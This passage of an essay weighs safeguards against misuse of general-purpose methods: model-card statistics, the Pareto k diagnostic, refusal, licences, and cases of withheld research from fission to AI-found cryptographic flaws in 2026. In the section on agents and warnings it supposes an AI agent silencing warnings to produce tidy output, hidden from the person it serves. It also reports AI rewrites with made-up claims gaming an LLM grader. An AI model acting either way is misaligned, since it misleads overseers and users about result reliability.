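$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

A small trial tends to miss rare mistakes. If only 1% of users would misapply the method, a trial with ten volunteers has about a 10% chance of including one of them. Volunteers who know that the author is watching may also be more careful than usual. The trial reveals almost nothing about malicious use, because people who plan to misuse the method are unlikely to volunteer.

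Structured foresight exercises cover a wider range of effects. The Montreal institute proposes that reviewers imagine how research would affect fictional but realistic people in different social positions. It also proposes that, before starting a project, researchers publish the results and social effects they expect, much as many psychologists publish their hypotheses before an experiment. Such exercises take little time and might reveal a harm that nobody had considered.

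There is little evidence that such exercises make predictions more accurate. The institute cites research on moral reasoning and experience from product design in support of the role-playing exercise. Neither measures whether participants foresee the effects of an algorithm better than people who think about it for an hour. A long list of imagined harms may also make an author more cautious but no better informed.

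An author who writes predictions down lets others check them later. Suppose an author predicts that 5% of users will apply a method outside its scope conditions, then examines 50 papers that used it a year later and finds that ten of them did. The author can then use an estimate of 20%, based on real use, to decide whether to change the software and how to release the next method.

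## What can documentation and built-in checks prevent?

An author who expects some users to misapply a method can write a warning, build a check into the software, or restrict who may use it. These safeguards differ mainly in how much they depend on the user. A program that stops without giving an answer affects everyone who runs it, including people who never read the warning in the paper.

### A limitations paragraph

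Authors should at least describe a method's weaknesses in the paper. This takes little work and reaches reviewers and other specialists, who can test the claims. But many people use a method through a package, or through a model that somebody else trained with it, and never read the paper. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing trained AI models, and found a reference to a paper for only 13.5% of them.

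Papers also seldom change after publication. Ghosh and colleagues released their approximate cross-validation method in 2020, but the clearest results on how such estimates go wrong for influential data points came out in 2024 and 2025. Someone who reads only the original paper won't find those results.

### Cards for data, models and methods

A card is a short document with fixed headings, and its author can update it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* for data sets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records what a data set contains, why its creators made it, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses are suitable. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, which record what a trained model is for, how its developers tested it, how well it works for different groups of people, and where it falls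 short.

Datasheets and model cards describe a finished product, whereas the *method cards* that David Adkins and colleagues proposed in 2022 show engineers how to reproduce a method, why its designers made their choices, and how to adapt it or fix its shortcomings. For example, a model card might state that a detector misses small objects, while a method card would explain what to change so that it finds them. Such instructions suit a general-purpose method better than a description does, because its failures depend on data that the user has yet to supply. But instructions for making a method work are not quite the same as advice on when not to use it.

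Most of the evidence on how people fill in cards concerns model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but those repositories accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections were filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
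|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Authors mostly described how they had built the model and left out where it fails, which takes extra work to find out. Software had apparently written 542 of the 639 environmental sections, using figures it recorded during training. A package could help remedy the omission in the same way, by writing the results of its own checks into a card.

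Newer counts are mixed. Erfan and colleagues found technical limitations documented for 16.7% of models in 2026, counting every model with more than 100 downloads, with or without a card. That is close to the 2022 figure, but the 2022 figure would be about 7.5% if it were counted over all repositories. Documentation may have improved, or the models people download may have better cards. Erfan and colleagues' tool for extracting fields from each model's page also found no statement of intended use anywhere. This can't be right, because *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of a sample of 100 cards, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a passage on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular ones.

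*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a card. But the safety sections often contained only general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without naming a test or an observed failure. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) had already called such documentation vague, and *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that intended use was among the headings authors most often left empty.

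It is harder to tell whether a good card changes behaviour. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They tracked downloads for three weeks before and after adding the cards, and compared them with downloads of similar models. Downloads of 16 models rose by 29%, while the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the other 26 changed about as much as those of the comparison group, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

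Downloads measure popularity, not correct use. If a model card brings in 29% more users, the share of users who make hidden errors has to fall by 22% to keep the number of hidden errors the same.

### A scope card for approximate cross-validation

A card for a general-purpose method should give most of its space to the conditions under which the method applies. The sample card below covers the method of Ghosh and colleagues, which uses a single fit to estimate the effect of dropping each observation.

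| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate leave-one-out prediction error when refitting the model for every observation would take too long. |
| Conditions | You fitted the model by minimising an objective with second derivatives. The Hessian is invertible at the fitted parameters. Only the weights on the observations change between folds. The main tests used models with at most 99 parameters. |
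| Known failures | The method understates the error on influential observations. In least squares, the squared error is 8% too small at a leverage of 0.2 and 96% too small at 0.9. At a leverage of 1 the method reports a perfect prediction. |
| Check to run | Compute the leverage of every observation from the Hessian you have already inverted. Refit the model without each of the five highest and compare. |
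| Fallback | If a few observations have a leverage above 0.2, refit exactly for those. If many do, use ordinary tenfold cross-validation. If the data contain near-copies or repeated measurements, leave out each group as a whole. |

The percentages come from a short calculation. If the full model misses an observation by $r$ and its leverage is $h$, exact cross-validation gives an error of $r/(1-h)$ and the approximation gives $r(1+h)$. The approximate squared error is therefore too small by a factor of

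$$\left(\frac{r(1+h)}{r/(1-h)}\right)^2=(1-h^2)^2.$$

The limit of 0.2 is a judgement, and an author whose users can tolerate more error could raise it. In the warehouse example, the tenth day has a leverage of 0.9, so an analyst who followed the card would refit the line without that day and find that unloading a van takes two hours, not 0.2 hours.

The card takes about a minute to read. Most of its entry on known failures is based on later research, so the card needs a date and someone to maintain it.

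### Warnings in the manual

A warning in the software manual reaches people who never saw the paper. But people usually consult a manual when they notice something has gone wrong, so they may miss the warning if the method fails silently.

Developers can put a warning in a program's output as well as in its manual. The R package loo, which estimates prediction error for Bayesian models, does this. Stan's *loo glossary*, part of the documentation for the Bayesian software Stan, explains that the standard error can be too small when there are few observations, and that the true one may be twice as large. The package's table for comparing models now prints "N < 100" beside any comparison with fewer than 100 observations, so users see the note even if they haven't read the glossary.

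### A check that runs by default: Pareto k

The package's best-known diagnostic goes further by testing whether the approximation worked on the user's own data. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) introduced the diagnostic together with the fast method it checks.

Their method starts from a sample of parameter values $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^S$ drawn from the posterior, often a few thousand. To estimate what the posterior would have been without observation $y_i$, it reweights the same draws instead of fitting the model again. Each draw gets the weight

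$$r_i^s=\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta^s)}.$$

Draws that fit $y_i$ poorly get more weight, because including $y_i$ made them less probable. This works well if leaving out $y_i$ changes the posterior only a little. If $y_i$ is very influential, the posterior without it lies in a region that contains few of the draws. A few draws then get nearly all the weight, and the result depends on which of those draws happened to be sampled.

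*Pareto k* measures how serious this is. The software fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest weights (the top 20% in the original version). When $k$ is positive, the chance of a weight larger than $t$ falls roughly in proportion to

$$t^{-1/k}$$

for large $t$. At $k=0.1$, doubling the size of a weight makes it about 1,000 times rarer. At $k=0.5$ it becomes only four times rarer, and from that point on the variance of the weights is infinite. At $k=1$ it becomes only twice as rare, and even the average is infinite, so no number of draws would settle it. The software also uses the curve to smooth the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable at the price of a small bias.

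In 2015 the authors advised warning users above 0.5, though they had seen good results up to 0.7. In a companion paper, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015), they recommended that any software with the method report values above 0.7. The current threshold depends on the number of draws:

$$k<\min\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}S},\;0.7\right).$$

The limit is 0.5 with 100 draws, 0.67 with 1,000, and stays at 0.7 above about 2,200. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) applies the same rule to leaving out whole groups.

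In linear regression, Pareto $k$ equals the leverage $h_i$ of observation $i$ if the noise has a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and the analyst has no prior information about the coefficients. The posterior variance of the fitted value is then $h_i\sigma^2$. If $e$ is the gap between the fitted and observed values, the weight grows like $\exp(e^2/2\sigma^2)$, while the chance of so large a gap shrinks roughly like $\exp(-e^2/2h_i\sigma^2)$. The chance of a weight larger than $t$ is therefore about $t^{-1/h_i}$, so $k=h_i$.

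The tenth day at the warehouse would therefore have a $k$ of about 0.9, and the other days about 0.01. An estimate from a few thousand draws would differ somewhat from these values, and a large error on the observation tends to raise it. The reweighting method has trouble with the same observation as the method of Ghosh and colleagues, but its user gets a warning.

Stan's *loo2 example* shows what such a user sees. It fits a Poisson regression to counts of cockroaches caught in 262 city apartments, though the counts vary much more than that model assumes. The software warns that 17 observations have a $k$ above 0.7, recommends tenfold cross-validation instead, and prints a summary.

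| Pareto k | Observations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.7 | 245 | good |
| 0.7 to 1 | 8 | bad |
| Above 1 | 9 | very bad |

It recommends tenfold cross-validation because each exact refit takes about as long as the original fit, so ten refits take less time than 17. The software still prints its estimate of predictive accuracy, −6,247.8, but prints "NA" for the estimate's computational error. A hurried reader can copy the estimate and overlook the rest.

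With a model that allows for more variation, only one observation had a high $k$. The software can refit the model without such an observation and use the exact result. This changed the estimate from −895.6 to −895.5. A high $k$ is a reason to check, but the error may be tiny.

A low $k$ does not show that the model is good. In Aki Vehtari's *Roaches cross-validation case study*, an extra step called moment matching, which shifts the draws towards the posterior without the observation, brought every $k$ for an unsuitable Poisson model below 0.7. The output then reported that all the values were good, although the model behaved as if it had about 278 parameters instead of its actual four, a clear sign that it did not fit the data. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) calls checking $k$ mandatory but also says that good values don't imply good predictions.

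The diagnostic also can't detect when leave-one-out cross-validation is the wrong check for the user's purpose. Suppose the clinic with ten blood-pressure readings from each patient wants to predict the readings of new patients. If it leaves out one reading at a time, it still fits the model to that patient's other nine. Every $k$ may be low and the estimate may match exact leave-one-out cross-validation, yet it will overstate how well the model predicts new patients' readings.

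### Do people and AI agents heed warnings?

There is little direct evidence on how often users act on a statistical warning, but forum posts show why some don't. In *Warning message about the value of pareto k* (Ni, 2020), a researcher studying decision-making asked whether to pay attention to values far above 0.7 or ignore them. The researcher had searched the web without fully understanding the answers, and got a reply a week after posting. In *Interpret pareto k diagnostic*, another user had found advice on what to do about too many high values, but not on how many were too many.

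Both users had noticed the warning and cared enough to ask, so they were probably more careful than average. They didn't know what to do next. The warnings in Stan's example are better in this respect because they include the command to run.

The brain-imaging survey is less encouraging. Most FSL users kept a lax cut-off or something close to it, although anyone could change the setting. Users may be similarly slow to act on a warning that leaves the questionable result on the screen.

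False alarms also make built-in checks less useful, especially when wrong results are rare. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong results and 5% of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 results are wrong, it flags 160 wrong ones and 40 sound ones, so one warning in five is false. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 16 wrong ones and 49 sound ones, so about three warnings in four are false. Users in the second case could reasonably learn to ignore the check, even though its error rates are the same in both.

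*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at NeurIPS in 2024 on how authors respond to automated criticism. Authors could use a tool built on GPT-4 that compared their checklist answers, including the one on limitations, with their paper. They submitted 234 papers, and over 70% of the 78 authors who answered a survey afterwards said they would revise the paper or the checklist. The participants were volunteers and the survey measured only intentions, but in 40 cases authors submitted a paper twice, and they tended to write longer justifications the second time.

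Longer justifications were not necessarily better. The researchers could make the tool much more lenient by having an AI rewrite the justifications, even when the rewrites included made-up claims. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and might be harder to fool. Still, an author who wants a good score can respond to the same criticism differently from one who wants an accurate limitations section.

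AI agents can solve the old problem of unread manuals, because they can read the whole manual for a user before every analysis. They may still not act on what they read, and the experiment above doesn't settle whether they would, since GPT-4 was checking documents there, not choosing methods. Software can make the right action easier. *Package 'loo'* (Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues, 2026), the November 2026 manual for loo, documents a named class for every warning, including one for high Pareto k values. A script can therefore stop when that warning appears, or switch automatically to a slower method.

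The manual explains how to use the same names to silence a warning. An agent told to produce tidy output could do this, and a person who reads only the agent's summary would never know. Saving the diagnostic with the result reduces this risk. For example, the comparison table in loo marks any model whose estimate depends on unreliable values, though the mark is lost if somebody copies only the number.

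Agents also need documentation that contains actual information. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, nearly every machine-readable record had a description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained more than placeholder text. A program that checked only whether the field existed would pass almost all the records.

### Software that refuses to return a result

Software can withhold a doubtful answer instead of printing it with a warning. This affects every user, including those who never read warnings. Some programs do this without anyone having planned it, as when an exact refit stops because a matrix is singular.

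In other cases a developer has to choose when the program should refuse. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a Python package that adds uncertainty estimates to existing machine-learning models and lets users make a model abstain when it is too uncertain. They tested many methods for choosing which photographs an image classifier should skip. An ordinary network that used its own uncertainty was hard to beat, and some specialised methods did consistently worse.

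The ordinary network was much less competitive at recognising when a picture was unlike any in its training data, and several other methods clearly outperformed it. This test matters more for scope conditions, because users who misapply a method often have data its developers never considered. A developer who chose the refusal rule for its success on familiar data could end up with a program that declines hard cases but confidently answers cases outside its scope.

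Refusal also has to compete with the alternatives people have. Take the check that flags 80% of wrong results and 5% of sound ones, with 200 wrong results in 1,000. If half the users heed a warning, 120 wrong results remain. If the program refuses instead, only 40 remain, although 40 people whose answers were sound must now use a slower method. But suppose a share $x$ of the people whose wrong results it blocked switch to another package and make the same mistake there. The number of wrong results is then

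$$40+160x,$$

which is lower than 120 only if $x$ is below one half. So a refusal prevents more errors than a warning only if fewer people get around it than would have ignored the warning.

This is a good argument for repairing the result where possible. The option in loo that refits the model for problematic observations gives users an answer they can trust, so they have no reason to stop using the package. R Documentation's *pareto-k-diagnostic* lists other remedies, including moment matching and models that are less sensitive to unusual observations. Refusal makes most sense when no repair is practical and a wrong answer could do serious harm.

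### Licences that restrict use

A behavioural-use licence lets people use, change and share a work as long as they don't use it for listed purposes, such as fraud or surveillance. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), and BLOOM, an open language model, was released under one in 2022. NeurIPS asks authors who release data or models to provide licences that state the intended uses and limitations.

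Such restrictions remain uncommon. Chae and colleagues found that 106 of the 500 most downloaded models (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy, usually as part of a custom licence. Another 61.4% had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. These licences come from the open-source tradition, and the formal definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to exclude any field of use. An author who adds such restrictions therefore can't call the work open source, and some projects won't include the code.

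Chae and colleagues explain why the restrictions are hard to enforce. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, if the user had no clear notice of them. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, and the licences grant broad rights. Copyright requires a human author, so it is also unsettled whether it protects a model's parameters. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer often can't see what they do with it.

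A further problem with licensing a general-purpose method is that copyright protects the code but not the algorithm. Muon's central step is one line of matrix algebra, so anyone who dislikes the licence can rewrite that line from the paper.

Licences work best on organisations that check them. If the licence for a fast approximation forbids using it to set drug doses without comparing its results with those of a slower method, a hospital's lawyers may insist on the comparison. The licence is less likely to deter a fraudster, who has no lawyers checking it and is already breaking more serious laws.

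### Which errors the safeguards prevent

Limitations paragraphs, cards and manuals mainly lower one of the four factors behind hidden harm from misapplication, the share of uses outside the scope conditions. They can also lower the harm per error by keeping a method out of high-stakes work, for example through a statement on a card that the model is not a clinical diagnostic tool. A default diagnostic lowers the share of errors that go undetected. Refusal does this more forcefully and also reduces the number of uses. A licence reduces uses in the fields it names, among people who obey it.

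Because these factors multiply, it helps to combine safeguards that act on different ones. In the earlier example with invented figures, a diagnostic cut the hidden errors from 180 to 60. If good documentation also cut the share outside the scope conditions from 20% to 15%, 45 would remain.

Documentation and built-in checks don't stop a determined malicious user. They help that user get a correct answer as much as they help anyone else, and a programmer can delete a check that prevents the software from running. The licence of the loo package, like other open-source licences, expressly permits changes to the code.

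A built-in block on misuse may delay a malicious user who can't program, but only until somebody shares a copy with the block removed. Authors can prevent such changes by keeping the code on their own server and running it on data that people send in, but then they haven't released the method.

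## When is holding back a method justified outside biology and cybersecurity?

Holding a method back might stop criminals whom no warning or licence would deter, but it also keeps the method from everyone else. Researchers in computer security and biology sometimes withhold methods anyway, and their experience suggests when doing so is justified.

### Four conditions for a useful delay

Security researchers follow a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. Someone who finds a security flaw in a web browser tells the browser's maker and says nothing in public while the company fixes it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally waits 90 days. Most browsers have been fixed by the time criminals read about the flaw.

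The delay works because four conditions hold. The hazard is specific, since the researcher can name the program and show how to break in. The company can fix the flaw. Other people can review the finding and judge how serious it is. Everyone knows when the delay will end, so the company can't ignore the problem and the researcher eventually gets the credit.

Biologists seldom have a quick fix, so they rely more on containment. By 2011 two laboratories had made versions of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, and flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, a pause that ended up lasting a year. The board reversed its advice within months, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. One obstacle to withholding the details was that nobody had a workable way to send them only to the health officials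 who needed them.

General-purpose methods meet these conditions in some cases and not in others.

| Condition | Hole in a browser | Error in a statistics package | Optimiser that saves 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific hazard | Yes | Yes | No, only slight help to anyone who trains a model |
| Someone who can fix it | The browser's maker | The package's maintainers | Nobody |
| Someone to review it | Security teams and national agencies | Maintainers and journal reviewers | Conference reviewers, often after the paper is online |
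| Agreed delay | Often 90 days | Until the next version | No natural end |

The middle column describes a real case in which Eklund and colleagues found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI while testing brain-imaging software. The developers fixed it in May 2015, before the results came out, and anyone who updated the software got the fix. Such a short delay is easy to justify for misapplication, because the maintainers and users want the same thing.

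Delaying the optimiser's release may achieve nothing. In the earlier example, a gang could afford a harmful task in about 21 and a half months, and a method that saved 20% would bring that forward by 32 days. If the author holds the method back for six months, the gang still gets it more than a year before it can afford the task, so the date doesn't change. The delay helps only against tasks that would otherwise become affordable during those six months, and then by 32 days at most. But if a method makes an infeasible task feasible, each month of delay postpones the harm by a month.

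### Why security is a misleading model

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed too much from the debate about software flaws. They accept that disclosure often favours defence in software. When a flaw is published, attackers learn about it, but publication also prompts the maker to write a patch, which millions of computers may install within days. They argue that nobody can assume that publishing AI research favours defence in the same way.

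Their comparison with other fields shows that the case for holding back a method depends heavily on how easily people can protect themselves once it is public. If somebody publishes a weakness in a common door lock, each owner has to buy a new lock, and many won't. Publishing details of a nuclear weapon greatly helps someone trying to build one but does almost nothing to help a city protect itself. Many harmful uses of AI work by deceiving people, and a company can't send out an update that makes everyone better at recognising a fake voice.

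This is a good reason to doubt that the problems caused by openness will resolve themselves, but it also weakens the case for a temporary delay. A 90-day delay is useful in security because somebody uses the time to write a patch. If nobody can write one, the author faces the same decision when the 90 days are over. To prevent the harm, the author would have to keep the method secret indefinitely, which is practical only if other people are unlikely to discover it independently.

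### Fission, 1939 and 1940

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released spare neutrons, they could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. He feared that Germany would build one first, so he asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject.

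Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris would not agree to withhold results. It had reported in March that fission releases neutrons, and Szilard and Enrico Fermi then published the similar results they had been holding back. In late April the French team estimated that each split releases about 3.5 neutrons (the modern figure is about 2.5). By the end of the month, physicists in Germany had written to their government about the possible uses. Szilard had a specific hazard in mind and only a handful of laboratories could do the work, but the agreement was voluntary, so one group's refusal was enough to end it.

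A second attempt, in 1940, was run through a committee. Two physicists at Berkeley had dismayed the British by publishing their discovery of a new element made from uranium. The American physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for journals to send papers on fission to the committee, which asked authors to delay publication. The journals recorded when each paper arrived so that its authors could claim priority later. Several papers appeared only after the war.

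This arrangement kept some useful facts from Germany. Fermi's team had found that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and did not publish the measurement. German physicists tested graphite that was probably impure, concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. The German project had many other problems, so it is hard to say how much this mattered. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer printed papers on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

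An author who wants to hold back a new optimiser is in a much weaker position than Breit's committee was. Thousands of people can test an idea for an optimiser on a rented computer, and most of them don't believe a war requires them to keep their results secret.

### Review of cryptography papers around 1980

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work on codes. When university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, became worried. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that presenting such papers to foreigners might break export law. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

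The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and a committee would consider disputes, but the author could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent papers in, others ignored the scheme, and open research on cryptography continued to grow.

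Under this scheme, the NSA reviewed papers but could not explain why a particular theorem was dangerous without revealing which codes it could break or which ones it used. Authors therefore had to trust an agency that had an interest in weak encryption abroad. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper on fast encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, after the NSA objected. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

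The scheme also restricted work that mostly helped defenders. Banks and shops later depended on the kind of encryption that academics developed in these years, and they would have waited longer for it if the NSA had been able to enforce the restrictions.

### GPT-2 and the Partnership on AI

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to apply staged release to AI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with about a twelfth as many. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

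In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. This replication, which Shevlane and Dafoe discuss along with the original decision, suggests that the full model was out of reach of ordinary users for about six months, and that OpenAI was then holding back something people could get elsewhere.

OpenAI used the nine months to work with outside researchers on detecting machine-written text and on how convincing people found it. When it released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This could mean that the caution worked, that the danger was small, or that misuse was hard to detect. The hazard was broad, since fake news and spam have many sources, and nobody could fix it. The delay still allowed some research and gave other developers an example to debate.

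The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities, published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to make discussing them normal. It asked research leaders to review these consequences earlier and to commend staff who find bad ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate review for risky papers.

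Conferences have made the most progress, through ethics reviews like those at NeurIPS and ICLR. Early review is less advanced, since Nishi and colleagues were still proposing it in 2026. None of the six recommendations includes a rule for when to withhold a paper, so authors still have to decide that themselves.

### OpenAI's faster algorithms

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for several of the most widely used computations. One was for the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that every MRI scanner and mobile phone uses the transform. Others were for multiplying large integers and for linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of vans.

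No risk assessment for these algorithms appears to be public. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, describes the October release as a large pile of manuscripts dumped on GitHub by employees who, for the most part, did not understand them. (The mathematicians' advisory group had recommended prompt release even for results that nobody understood.)

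An acceleration technique for such basic operations sounds like the most general risk imaginable, since it could speed up hospitals and criminals alike. In practice it speeds up neither. The old multiplication method takes a number of steps proportional to $n\log n$ for integers with $n$ binary digits. The new one takes a number proportional to

$$n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

for some small positive $\varepsilon$. The formula leaves out a constant factor, which is usually large for elaborate algorithms. Suppose, generously, that $\varepsilon=0.1$ and that the new method's constant is only twice the old one's. The new method is then faster only if

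$$2n(\log_2 n)^{0.9}<n\log_2 n,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \log_2 n>2^{10}=1{,}024.$$

The integers would need more than $2^{1024}$ digits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call such algorithms *galactic*. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) applies the term to the multiplication algorithm and to most, but not all, of the recent AI discoveries of this kind.

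The later result on the Fourier transform makes a larger difference in theory. Maier explains that it replaces the factor $\log N$ with roughly its square root, in a theoretical model that counts only weighted sums of two values. For a million samples, this turns a factor of 20 into about 4.5. The gain would disappear if the new method's constant were more than 4.5 times the old one's, and the model also ignores the time a real computer spends moving data in memory. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, had described OpenAI's earlier algorithm as faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". Companies solve enormous linear programming problems every day with older methods, so a better guarantee for the worst case doesn't by itself save them time.

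Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the confusion to a 1965 paper by the mathematician Jack Edmonds. Edmonds noted that the dictionary defines "efficient" as "adequate in operation or performance", but he needed a mathematical meaning. Theorists came to judge algorithms by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. That growth rate can reveal a danger that small tests miss, but anyone assessing risk also needs to know the problem size at which the new method becomes faster than the old one. Honest users need the same figure to decide whether to switch.

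OpenAI's decision to publish was therefore reasonable, although the published idea may help somebody find a practical version. Withholding the papers would probably not have prevented that for long. Harvey expects models of similar ability to become public and then cheap, and thinks such results were bound to appear soon anyway.

### The weaknesses in current cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, did not publish the methods behind another set of discoveries. In a joint statement on December 5th, they announced that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new *post-quantum* standards, which are designed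 to withstand quantum computers.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed the centre, so this second opinion is not fully independent.

This case meets the conditions much better than an optimiser does. The hazard is specific, and organisations can already repair it by switching to the post-quantum standards. On December 2nd the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch immediately. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the episode has also shown the value of agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it.

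The repair has a limit that a browser patch doesn't have, because new encryption can't protect messages that attackers have already collected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital needs each message to stay secret for five years. A message sent with the old encryption is exposed if attackers collect it and can break that encryption within five years.

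| Attackers can break the old encryption in | Hospital replaces it in | Future messages exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3 years | 3 years' worth |
| 6 years | 3 years | 2 years' worth |
| 4 years | 1 year | 1 year's worth |
| 6 years | 1 year | None |

In these invented figures, holding the attack back for two years protects one year's worth of messages, and replacing the encryption two years sooner protects two years' worth. Doing both protects everything the hospital sends from now on. Secrecy helps most when people use the time to make repairs, so the companies were right to combine it with a public call to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical ones earlier.

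The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, but they have not announced a date for publishing the findings. If they wait until every old system is gone, the findings may stay unpublished for decades.

Anthropic met all four conditions more closely when it handled a different discovery, about the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the company privately shared its findings with several cryptographers in November. A new group of respected cryptographers assessed the findings and found no practical break of the standards in use. Anthropic published on November 30th, so the restriction lasted weeks at most and ended with an outside assessment that anyone could read.

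Even this short secret was hard to keep. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a *hash* of the paper's title, a code computed from the text that lets people prove later what they knew without revealing it now. But anybody can check a guess by computing its hash, and Michael DeBono, with the help of two AI models, tried plausible titles until one matched. Knodel also complains that people took the existence of the review group as a sign of catastrophe.

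### Did the companies pause their research?

Stopping research is different from withholding a discovery. The joint statement announces no pause, but The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from December 6th, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. By these accounts, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

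The Reuters sources also said the NSA was considering rules for this work. Under these rules, researchers in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at significant findings, and commercial AI models would give people less help finding weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

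The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports secrecy about some findings but not a slowdown in research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes responsible disclosure where deployed systems need time for repairs. But Goldwasser argues that people trust modern cryptography because experts have openly attacked it for decades, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.)

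Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports the second argument, though only for groups with models of similar ability. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, mentions estimates that the best Chinese models are around 90 days behind. If that also holds for cryptography, a pause that began in October would use up the lead by the end of January. Until then, the pause might prevent the theft of new attacks, which VandeHei reports was one of intelligence officials' fears. After that, it would mainly keep American defenders from learning what others could find.

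Pausing research also differs from delaying publication because nobody knows what a pause prevents. A company can compare the hazard and benefit of a finding it withholds, but not of the attacks and warnings it misses by stopping the research.

### Does anyone depend on the computation being slow?

Encryption is safe only because certain computations take too long, but nobody's safety depends on the Fourier transform being slow. That is why the cryptographic weaknesses should be restricted and the Fourier algorithm should be public. Both are mathematics and AI found both, so neither fact can justify treating them differently.

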